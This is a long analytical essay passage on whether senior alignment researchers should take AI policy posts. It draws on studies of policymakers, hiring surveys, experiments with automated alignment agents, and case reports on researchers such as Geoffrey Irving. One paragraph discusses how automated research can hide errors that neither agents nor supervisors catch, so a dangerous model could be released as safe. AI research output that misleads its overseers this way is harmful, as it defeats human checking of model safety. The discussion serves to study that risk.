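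## What seniority adds in government: studies of policymakers and of expertise

In the theory section's example of an important post, the group leader would achieve 30 units a year and the newcomer 20. She might achieve more for two reasons, credibility and tacit judgment. Credibility is how far officials believe and act on what she says because of who she is. Tacit judgment affects whether her advice is right.

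The two multiply each other. Suppose an adviser makes recommendations on a series of technical decisions. Each correct recommendation that officials follow gains 1 unit, and each wrong one they follow loses 1. If officials follow a fraction c of the recommendations, whether right or wrong, and a fraction q are correct, the average value of a recommendation is

c × (q − (1 − q)) = c × (2q − 1).

| Adviser | Recommendations officials follow (c) | Recommendations that are correct (q) | Average value |
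|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 40% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Group leader with more credibility but the same judgment | 60% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Group leader with more credibility and better judgment | 60% | 90% | 0.48 |
| Famous researcher advising outside her specialty | 60% | 60% | 0.12 |

With these invented numbers, credibility alone makes the group leader 1.5 times as valuable as the newcomer, the same multiple as in the theory section's example. Slightly better judgment raises the multiple to 2. The last row shows that credibility is dangerous without good judgment, because officials would follow the famous researcher's bad advice as readily as her good advice.

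### How officials respond to evidence

Who tells officials about research matters little unless officials act on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do. At a convention of Brazilian mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Some 15 to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% sent them.

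So a single talk can change policy, at least when the policy is cheap, simple and already familiar. An experienced local presenter gave the talk, and a trusted association of municipalities organised it with well-known universities. We can't tell how much the presenter or the organisers contributed, because Hjort and colleagues didn't vary them. They list the credibility of different sources among the open questions.

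Officials often misread the research they receive. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops. The officials expected development programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did, and were more certain of their estimates, although they said they knew less about the programmes. When shown new results, participants responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. Afterwards, the range in which they thought the true effect lay was 31% narrower than it should have been.

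The researchers showed these biases too. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in either bias, and suggest that the groups started with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence. Only 162 of the participants came from the workshops, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that doing research makes people better at interpreting a new result. The researchers' advantage was that they knew the earlier studies and were less sure of themselves.

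Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found that American local officials pay little attention to how researchers reached a result. They showed 1,713 officials pairs of imaginary programmes with randomly varied details and asked which they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme backed by a randomised experiment, usually the strongest evidence that a programme works, than one backed by reports from a focus group, and the true difference could be zero. Officials also rated the research on programmes with large effects as more reliable, although its methods were no better.

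Only 0.7% of the officials Spohn and colleagues contacted took part, and the programmes concerned housing, criminal justice and employee wellbeing. If officials who deal with AI behave similarly, a badly designed safety test with an impressive result could persuade them as easily as a sound one. An adviser who could spot the bad design would then be very useful, provided officials listened to her.

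### Who delivers the evidence

The political scientist Carey Doberstein asked public servants in British Columbia to rate the credibility of policy studies, and varied the stated authors. According to UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), many found a report more credible when it appeared to come from a university than from a think tank or advocacy group. Doberstein writes in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that many policy professionals seem to believe most think tank research lacks credibility.

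This could be a problem for alignment researchers, many of whom work at companies and non-profits. Policymakers might listen more to a young university researcher than to a senior researcher from an advocacy group. A background at an AI laboratory can also count against an expert, as it did when the alignment researcher Collin Burns was removed from a government post.

However, officials often use sources they might rate poorly. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) reports that government bodies at every level rely most heavily on think tanks for science-based policy knowledge. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different countries and measure different things. An official who trusts professors more may still cite a think tank because its report covers the question she is working on and arrived before her deadline.

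Officials also respond to characteristics that have little to do with expertise. *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, by Hawkins, reports a trial of which messages made more than 2,000 government officials in Peru want to look at a website summarising development research. The officials favoured messages from American students over messages from Peruvian students by wide margins, a gap that can't have come from rank because both groups were students. The messenger's gender made no difference.

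Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, came closer to measuring how much an expert's recommendation influences policymakers. They asked 172 government officials and aid agency staff to choose between imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment, some of which a local expert had recommended. Government officials would accept a programme whose effect was 5.4 percentage points smaller if the expert recommended it. That difference is about as large as the entire effect of a typical cash transfer programme, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 11.3. The estimate for aid agency staff was 2.9 points and more precise.

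The recommendation multiplied the odds that a government official would choose a programme by about 1.3. If the official would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either programme, it would raise the chance from 50% to about 56%. The difference between a senior expert's recommendation and a junior's is presumably smaller than that increase, but it could still be large relative to the effect of either recommendation. If the junior's raised the chance by 4 percentage points and the senior's by 6, the senior would be 1.5 times as persuasive. An anonymous expert in a questionnaire probably also has less effect than a colleague whom an official sees every day.

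None of these experiments compared a senior expert with a junior one, and measuring the gap through real policy decisions would be very hard. Suppose a junior presenter raised the use of reminder letters from 32% to 42%, the increase found in Brazil, and a senior presenter raised it to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1,550 mayors to attend for each presenter. About 330 attended the session that Hjort and colleagues ran, and the US Congress has only 535 voting members. A trial with only a few hundred policymakers could therefore miss a difference large enough to decide who should take a policy post.

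A survey adapting Doberstein's method to test the effect of seniority would be easier. Researchers could give officials the same analysis of an AI safety proposal, attributed at random to the head of a research group or to a recent graduate. This would measure only the effect on credibility, because the analysis would be equally good in both cases.

### Scientific prominence and political party

Policy documents offer indirect evidence on whether scientific standing matters. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined about 49,000 documents from US congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a clear ideology. Of the papers that only Democratic-controlled committees cited, 48% were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 44% of those that only Republican-controlled committees cited. Both shares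 are about nine times what random selection would produce.

Congress uses prominent science more than obscure science, but this doesn't show that its members care who wrote it. Staff may cite well-known papers because those papers are better or easier to find. If a prominent paper can influence Congress by itself, its author can have some effect on policy without leaving research, which weakens the case for moving her into policy.

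The value of scientific standing also seems to depend on the audience. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. About 44% of the Democrats completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 10% of the Republicans. Including those who partially trusted scientists, the figures were 96% and 64%.

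A distinguished researcher might therefore gain less from her reputation in a Republican office than in a Democratic one. The survey measured attitudes toward scientists in general, though, so it doesn't show whether Republicans who distrust scientists make exceptions for the best ones.

Some research does reach both parties. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both parties had cited only 6.7% of papers with at least two citations in policy documents, about half the share expected if party made no difference. Other scientists had cited these bipartisan papers, on average, 63 times as often as was normal for their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one party cited. Furnas and Wang suggest that scientific prominence may be necessary for recognition by both parties but isn't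 sufficient. Citation by both parties fell especially far short in computer science, at only 20 to 25% of the expected rate.

Congress is also unlikely to come across alignment research through citations. Papers cited in committee documents were about eight years old on average, and fewer than 2% were preprints (papers released before peer review). Much alignment research is newer than that, and a lot of it appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts. Somebody who understands the research, but who needn't have produced it, may therefore have to bring it to officials' attention.

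### Experience of government

A senior researcher who moves into government is often new to the parts of the job other than research. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman, 2020) scores members of Congress on how many bills they introduce, how far those bills get and how important the bills are. Members with more experienced legislative staff tended to have higher scores. The study doesn't prove that experience caused the difference, because effective members may also attract experienced staff and keep them for longer.

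The experience in question was of Congress. Someone early in their career who has worked there for two years has more of it than a professor on her first day. The professor may learn faster, but she could spend much of a one-year fellowship finding out how an idea becomes a bill and who can block it.

Knowledge of this kind also mattered to the local officials whom Spohn and colleagues surveyed. Officials were 8.9 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme when political conditions were favourable, such as when the city council supported it, than when they were unfavourable. They were 5.4 points more likely to recommend a programme if it could use existing staff, budgets or procedures. Both effects were larger than that of replacing a focus group with a randomised experiment. Yet few of the nearly 16,000 research documents that Spohn and colleagues analysed discussed the political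 context.

Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if its description gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. For example, a safeguard that reduces dangerous answers from 4% to 2% can be described as cutting them by 50% or by two percentage points. A junior analyst can quickly learn to give the percentage change.

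When a senior candidate has also worked in government, it is hard to know whether her research record or her government experience makes her effective. A scientist with a long record and no government experience could be much less useful to a legislator than her CV suggests. A junior person who stays in policy will gain that experience anyway.

### Judgment that nobody can fully write down

The main case for tacit judgment comes from a very different field, nuclear weapons design. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave, but the programs simplified the physics. The designers therefore had to judge when to trust a prediction and how far a new design could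 safely depart from one that had already worked. They learned this from experienced colleagues and from seeing their predictions succeed or fail in nuclear tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build their first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project took about three years, while the Soviet Union needed four and Britain more than five. The Soviet Union had spies' detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, so if written knowledge were enough, both should have been much faster than the Americans. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to build plants to produce the plutonium. But MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the designers retired without successors, some of the ability to make nuclear weapons could disappear even if the documents survived.

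Testing an AI model calls for similar judgment. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help someone break into a computer network. It may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or the wrong software. A written procedure can list common mistakes, but a person who has run hundreds of these tests is more likely to notice that a result looks wrong and may know which small changes tend to reverse it.

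Weapons designers acquired good judgment partly by learning from tests when they were wrong. The comparison with alignment researchers is limited, because they get the same kind of correction when they predict how a current model will behave, but very little when they predict whether their methods will control a future system far more capable than any existing one. Ten years of research may therefore make someone a much better judge of a test result than of a long-term safety plan, and officials may not realise this.

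Judgment can also go out of date. A researcher who spends three years in a congressional office stops running experiments while the models and methods change, though at a testing institute she can keep practising. Because judgment comes from doing research, a doctoral student who runs experiments every day may have better judgment in a narrow area than a group leader who has spent five years managing people. Career stage is therefore only a rough guide to judgment, and productivity rank may be a better one, because choosing experiments well should lead to better research. But none of the studies here tested whether the most productive researchers give the best technical advice.

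### Understanding a field without contributing to it

An official who can't do alignment research may still be able to discuss it well. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialist field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently without being able to contribute research to it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with specialists.

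Collins took part in a test of the idea. He had studied physicists who search for gravitational waves for over thirty years, but had never done their research. He and one of the physicists each answered a set of technical questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins's were.

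Thirty years is much longer than most policy advisers could spend learning about alignment, though they might not need to reach that standard. Collins and Evans also warn that reading is a poor substitute for conversation. Someone who learns a field only from its papers may not know which ones specialists have quietly dismissed. A newcomer who did his master's in an active research group and still talks to its members has a good chance of developing interactional expertise, whereas one who took an online course and then moved to Washington may know only the papers.

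An adviser who passes a test of conversation may still make bad decisions. He may be able to repeat what specialists think about a known problem but do badly with a new one on which they have not yet formed a view. But if the group leader stays in research, the newcomer can still use some of her judgment by consulting her on difficult questions.

In the table at the start of this section, she is worth 0.48 per recommendation and he is worth 0.24. If her help made his recommendations as accurate as hers, his value would rise to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which removes a third of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from credibility, and he could close some of it by telling officials that she agrees with him or by bringing her to an important meeting. This arrangement depends on him recognising the questions he can't answer. The officials in Vivalt and Coville's study were more certain than the researchers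 despite being less familiar with the programmes, so a confident newcomer may not always ask for help.

### Which policy tasks need a researcher

80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* separates technical governance research, which needs many of the same skills as AI safety research, from policy work, where political and bureaucratic skills matter equally. Designing an evaluation is clearly technical governance research. *Techies Wanted*, a guide to AI policy work for people with technical backgrounds, lists experimental design among the qualifications, and for some roles the ability to turn a vague concept into a clear measure. For example, an official who wants to know whether a model could speed up AI research must first decide what would count as speeding it up.

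Assessing a developer's safety argument may take even more judgment. Suppose a company claims that its model is safe to release because monitoring software would catch any harmful behaviour. The company's own experts wrote the argument, so its weak point is unlikely to be an obvious mistake and may instead be an experiment they never ran. An official with interactional expertise can follow the argument and ask other specialists what they think of it. But if the details are confidential, he may not be able to show it to any of them, and then someone in the government must be able to find the problem alone.

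Briefings mostly need accurate explanation. *Techies Wanted* gives the second-hand example of an influential policymaker who hadn't known that fine-tuning a model (training it further to change its behaviour) takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to create it. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to support restrictions on openly releasing some models. Any recent graduate in machine learning could have explained it. The group leader and the newcomer would both answer such an easy question correctly nearly every time, so only a difference in credibility could justify sending the group leader.

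Drafting rules falls in between. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain level of performance. According to 80,000 Hours, within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design, but with one specification altered just enough to put it below the limit. To foresee this, someone drafting the rule needed to ask a few chip designers how they would get round it and to understand their answers, but didn't need to be able to design a chip.

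| Task | Technical skill it mainly needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an evaluation | Ability to do the research | An experienced researcher, or a strong junior with recent practice |
| Judging a developer's safety argument | Ability to do the research, especially if outsiders can't see the details | The same, preferably someone who has worked on similar systems |
| Drafting a technical rule | Competent conversation with specialists | A junior with good contacts |
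| Briefing an official | Accurate basic knowledge and clear explanation | Most technical graduates who write well |

If this division is right, the case for sending experienced researchers is strongest for testing institutes and much weaker for congressional offices. The division is based mainly on what the tasks involve, since nobody seems to have compared how well senior and junior people perform them.

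### Being hired and having influence

In *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours repeats its earlier claim that even modest technical degrees are valued in Washington. It adds that many roles need less technical expertise than people assume, and that explaining things clearly often matters more than working at the frontier of research. This is good evidence against the view that only senior researchers can enter AI policy.

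It is much weaker evidence of what they achieve there. An employer may want a computer science graduate because nobody else in the office can read a technical paper, and still give the graduate's opinion little weight when a decision is politically difficult. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under President Biden had degrees from Ivy League universities. That suggests prestige helps people reach influential posts, but a degree from a famous university is different from a distinguished research record, and many junior candidates have such a degree.

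A reputation may matter most in a crisis. *The US AI policy landscape* describes how COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. Officials had no time to find out which unknown graduates had good judgment. A similar AI emergency could make a senior researcher's reputation far more valuable. But she might not need to be in government beforehand, since officials who already knew of her could call her at her laboratory.

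80,000 Hours says that one substantial, widely read analysis of an issue such as computing power or information security can quickly establish its author as a credible voice, even without an extensive CV, but it gives no figures on how often this happens. A junior researcher who gains credibility this way may have more influence on that issue than a famous scientist who has never written about policy.

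How much personal standing matters also depends on whose name is on the advice. A congressional staffer's memo may reach other offices as his member's position, so its readers respond to the member's standing. The staffer has to convince only the member, who sees his work every day and can judge it without relying on his title. The director of a testing institute has to persuade ministers and companies who may have met her only once or twice. A senior researcher's reputation would therefore probably help her much more as a director than as a staffer.

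## What hiring data and automated research in AI safety show

Whether alignment can spare a senior researcher for a post like that depends partly on how many it has. The broadest account of the job market is Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of published material on hiring. Żurek finds a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. She also reports that policy work needs people who combine technical and policy skills, and experienced political operators.

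She had been in the field for four months when she wrote it, and she warns that much of her evidence comes from a few organisations that publish a lot. The main one is MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Several of her figures have no published source.

| Claim in the review | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 | No source or breakdown in the text |
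| Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants | Żurek's own data, unpublished when she wrote |
| About 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety | MATS's report on its own alumni, and a rough count of several programmes' alumni |
| Policy fellowships produce a number of fellows "in the mid-hundreds" each year | Żurek's best guess |
| Policy employers need people with both kinds of skill, and political operators | Unpublished data |

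The range of 2,000 to 2,500 also appears in an earlier announcement of a training programme, which attributes it to around 20 research fellowships without listing them. That would be an average of 100 to 125 fellows per programme. MATS takes about 120 fellows in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. By August 2026 it had trained a little over 527 researchers in five years, according to its *Recruiting Lead* (2026). The total is plausible only if many other programmes are nearly as big as a MATS cohort or run several cohorts a year. The number of new researchers is smaller than the total because one person can complete two or three fellowships.

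The 3% figure is too low for MATS. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, so it accepted about 5% of them. A single programme's acceptance rate also overstates how hard it is to get a place somewhere. Someone who applied to five programmes that each accepted 3% of applicants would have a 14% chance of at least one place, if the decisions were independent.

The 80% figure is probably too high for fellowships in general. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* counts only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. Its author calls the results directional.

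This affects the career choice because rejected applicants are potential replacements. Żurek notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so fellowships probably reject some people who are as good as some they accept. If a fellow leaves for a policy post and someone nearly as good takes the next place, the field loses only the difference between them.

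### The shortage of supervisors

The main evidence for a shortage of supervisors is a report by John Teichman for MATS, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that even well-funded organisations cannot take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few of them well. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't get permission to add posts.

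The report summarises impressions and does not count vacancies or supervisors. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly concludes that employers mainly lack people who can lead work independently. MATS and BlueDot both train junior people for the field, so they have an interest in how others see its needs. But a shortage of supervisors is an awkward finding for them, which makes it more believable.

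Under this shortage, sending a senior researcher into policy also removes a supervisor. In the theory section's example of an important post, the total was 31 units a year if the group leader took the post and 30 if the newcomer did. The 31 included 1 unit of research by the newcomer, who now may not find anyone to supervise him. Suppose he produces nothing, and four other juniors in her group, who each produce 1 unit a year, produce half as much without her. The total if she takes the post is then 31 − 1 − 2 = 28, which is less than the 30 if he takes it, so he should go. His departure would also free a place for one of the many applicants whom the fellowships rejected.

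The shortage can also change which senior researcher should move into policy. The earlier comparison of three candidates favoured sending a senior researcher of typical productivity over a top one by 5 units a year. But Żurek points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If the typical senior researcher runs a large team that would lose more than 5 units a year without her, and the top researcher works alone, the top researcher should take the post, even though a count of their papers would favour sending the typical one.

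One survey has tried to put money values on senior and junior staff. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, how much money would compensate their organisation for leaving a role empty. The average answers were $272,222 for a junior role and $1,450,000 for a senior one. The averages for having to hire their second choice instead of their first were $88,737 for a junior role and $455,278 for a senior one.

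By these averages, an organisation that hires its second choice instead of its first loses about a third of the role's value, in both junior and senior roles. The loss in dollars is about five times as large for the senior role. The field may lose more than the organisation, because the second choice may have to leave another useful job.

The median respondent valued senior staff at four to five times as much as junior staff, well below the ten-to-one ratio in the theory section's example. However, only 25 of the forum's attendees took the survey, and some found the questions hard to understand. Their answers to each question typically differed by a factor of a hundred or more. The respondents were also valuing staff at organisations that mostly build the movement, where a senior person may be worth more or less than in research.

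### What the policy side lacks

A shortage of political operators doesn't justify moving a group leader who has never worked in government into policy. Governance employers MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that much of this can be learned only by working there. The group leader would know as little about it as any other newcomer, and could do little to teach others. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, so its evidence on governance is weaker.

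Someone with both technical and policy skills could be an experienced researcher who has learned about government, or a machine learning graduate who has spent two years in a congressional office. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) supports the second route. The 38 leaders Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed found people with policy experience hard to hire, but thought one to three years of it was plenty for someone to start making a difference. A newcomer could gain that much experience in less time than a group leader would need to hand over her projects.

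This evidence covers ordinary vacancies. A survey of employers can't show who should direct a testing institute, because that job opens only once every few years. Żurek says that policy hiring is the part of her review she is least certain about, and that almost no current information on it is public. The most comprehensive public account she found dates from 2023.

### Selecting for research and hiring for policy

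Christopher Clay argued in 2025 that AI safety is wrong to fill many policy jobs with people it selected for research. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and thought only three were for people who did not want to be researchers. The research fellowships accepted fewer than 5% of applicants. Research fellows were more likely to stay in the field, and employers saw the fellowship as a sign of commitment, so they also went into advocacy, management and policy. Since the field had chosen them for research, policy was probably their second-best skill.

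Clay conjectured that a person at the 94th percentile in research, who would just miss a place, could be at the 99th percentile in government work. He had no data on this and rated his confidence in this part of the argument as medium to low.

The conjecture depends on how strongly research ability and policy ability are correlated. Suppose both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5. A person at the 94th percentile in research then has about a 4% chance of being in the top 1% for policy, so Clay's example would be unusual. But his broader point still holds. If 1,000 people apply and the fellowships take the 50 best researchers, only three or four of the ten best potential officials will be among them, and the other six or seven will be among the 950 rejected. An accepted applicant is still about ten times as likely as a rejected one to be among those ten, which may be why employers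 find the filter useful.

If Clay is right, a rejected applicant with a gift for politics may be a better choice for the important post than either the group leader or the newcomer. He has little research to give up, because no fellowship or employer will supervise it, so he would be the best of the three if he could achieve more than 20 units a year in the post.

Clay cites the Rethink Priorities survey as evidence that research is not the field's main shortage. Respondents rated leadership and strategy, management, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit for. But Rethink Priorities asked them about the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on global health and farm animals. The organisers had chosen attendees with a focus on the movement's branding and funding, so the high rating for media skills is not surprising.

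Clay's count of fellowships may also be out of date, or narrower than it appears. Żurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles. Some train people in policy research, which Clay may have counted as research.

Two people who replied to Clay disagreed with him about who makes a good manager. He had compared two applicants for a senior management job, a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager and a business graduate who had managed people at a technology company. An experienced hiring manager said he would hire the former fellow, because he could train a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but could not give the business graduate enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, saying that he had taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruism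 organisation and all of them dropped out.

These replies are persuasive for research teams, whose managers have to choose between technical projects. They are less persuasive for a legislator's office, where the skills that are hard to teach may be political. A researcher who can't accept partial wins or work with people she disagrees with may be as hard to train as a manager who is afraid of mathematics. One failed course is also weak evidence that adults can't learn enough about AI to advise on it, since an adviser needs much less mathematics than a researcher.

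### What automated researchers can do

So far we have assumed that a researcher's output depends on her own work and her colleagues'. AI agents can now do some alignment research, which changes how much the field loses when a researcher leaves.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten known problems, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying ways to train a small model to behave better, and sharing the results. Automatic tests scored each method and disqualified it if the model's general abilities became significantly worse.

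The researchers then asked 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing a method for the same tests. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The total costs also differ less than the hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, but running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Neither total includes the computing power for training models.

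Another of their experiments bears more directly on the value of senior researchers. In 30 runs, they gave the agents a human idea as a starting point, and in another 30 they let the agents choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance seemed to add nothing.

We can infer little from that result about a group leader with ten years of experience. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 28 participants, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. People had also made important choices before the agents started, including which problems to work on and which tests would measure progress.

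In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more of those choices to the agents. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, by a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

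The agents did all the engineering, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with hypotheses much like the original authors', then abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, poorly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When automated reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and continued. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

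Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, which may do better.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Agents did well when people had already defined success and a computer could measure it, but badly when the agents had to decide whether a result answered the question and when to start again.

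### Whether automation makes it easier to spare a senior researcher

This evidence may mean that experiments will become easy to run, which would make judgment about what to try and what to believe more valuable. Employers interviewed by MATS already expected this. They said senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. They also expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. By contrast, MATS's earlier report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), found that the largest AI companies wanted experienced people to work through a backlog of experiments. MATS has not checked how accurate its 2024 forecasts were.

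*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep people with good judgment in research. It argues that much alignment work involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice, and developers could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. If experienced researchers catch even some of these errors, their time becomes more valuable as the volume of automated research grows. But they would also become more valuable in policy posts at a government testing institute that has to assess the same research.

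Suppose agents triple the group leader's research from 10 units a year to 30, but only double the newcomer's from 1 to 2. The research gap becomes 28 units, far more than the leader's advantage of 10 in the important post, so the newcomer should take the post.

The other reading is that agents will soon do most research better than people can, including the parts that need judgment. If so, a senior researcher who stays in her job has only a few more years of useful research ahead of her, while governments may still need people whom officials trust. Time for policy work would then be scarcer than time for research.

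Suppose human research keeps its present value for two years and is worth nothing after that. Over five years, the original example gives these totals:

| Who takes the post | Total over five years |
|---|---|
| Newcomer throughout | 120 |
| Newcomer for two years, then the group leader | 150 |
| Group leader throughout | 152 |

If we include the supervision losses from earlier in this section, the total for sending her immediately falls to 146, and the best plan is for him to go first and her to replace him. That works only if she can get the post later and the government hasn't made its main decisions by then. It also assumes she would notice when her research had stopped mattering, which may be difficult after ten years of working on it.

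The evidence from 2026 favours the first reading for open-ended research, at least with the models Kirgis and colleagues tested. For problems with a clear automatic test, the second reading may already be close to true. In an early trial by Chen and colleagues, an agent using a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a safety score of 65% in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The trial covered only the same ten problems, and two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

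How much research the field loses when someone moves into policy increasingly depends on the kind of research they do. A senior researcher who mainly improves scores on known failures may give up much less than her publication record suggests, because agents could soon do that work. One who works out which failures to look for, or finds the flaw in an experiment that everyone else believes, would be much harder to replace. Many newcomers start by improving scores on known failures, so the field loses less research if they move into policy now. But they may also need that work to develop the judgment they would need as the next group leaders.

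## Researchers who moved into government: case reports

Several well-known alignment researchers have moved into government, so we can compare what happened to them with what the earlier examples assumed. One case is enough to show that a researcher can keep doing research in a policy post, or that a government can drop its new director within a week, but a handful is too few to estimate how often either happens. We also don't know what Geoffrey Irving would have discovered if he had stayed at DeepMind, or what British officials would have done without him.

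The cases also over-represent prominent people. We hear about researchers who took senior posts, but rarely about those whom governments turned down or who left quietly after a year. Most accounts of what the researchers achieved come from the researchers themselves, their employers and the politicians they worked for, who all have reasons to describe the work favourably.

| Person | Background | Post | Time in the post | How it ended |
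|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist, UK AISI | About two years | Left to found an alignment nonprofit; still advises AISI |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI; founded a research nonprofit | Head of AI safety, then senior technical adviser, US institute | Over two years | Still an adviser, but joined the OpenAI Foundation's board |
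| Collin Burns | Alignment researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Director, CAISI | Days | The government replaced him |
| Chris Fall | Government science manager | Director, CAISI | Three months | Resigned |
| Jade Leung | AI governance | Chief technology officer, UK AISI, and adviser to the prime minister | At least two and a half years at AISI | Moved to part-time advisory roles |

### Geoffrey Irving

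Irving was a top-ranked senior researcher by most standards. He co-led a theorem-proving team at Google Brain, then a safety team at OpenAI, then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024). His best-known idea is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers that are too hard to check directly. Perrigo, who profiled him for TIME in 2024, called him one of the most respected names in the field.

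Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI the following April. His *Why I joined AISI* makes an argument much like the one in the theory section. He thought every part of AI safety needed more people, but that technical work close to policy needed them most, especially senior ones. He argued only that a few more technical safety researchers should do such work, and said it would be bad if all of them did. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice.

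Irving also felt uneasy about safety work inside AI companies because it also speeds up AI progress. If he is right, the research a company scientist gives up is worth less than it seems. Suppose the group leader's 10 units of research also do 3 units of harm by speeding up AI. The research gap between her and the newcomer then shrinks from 9 units to 6, which makes the case for sending her to the important post much stronger.

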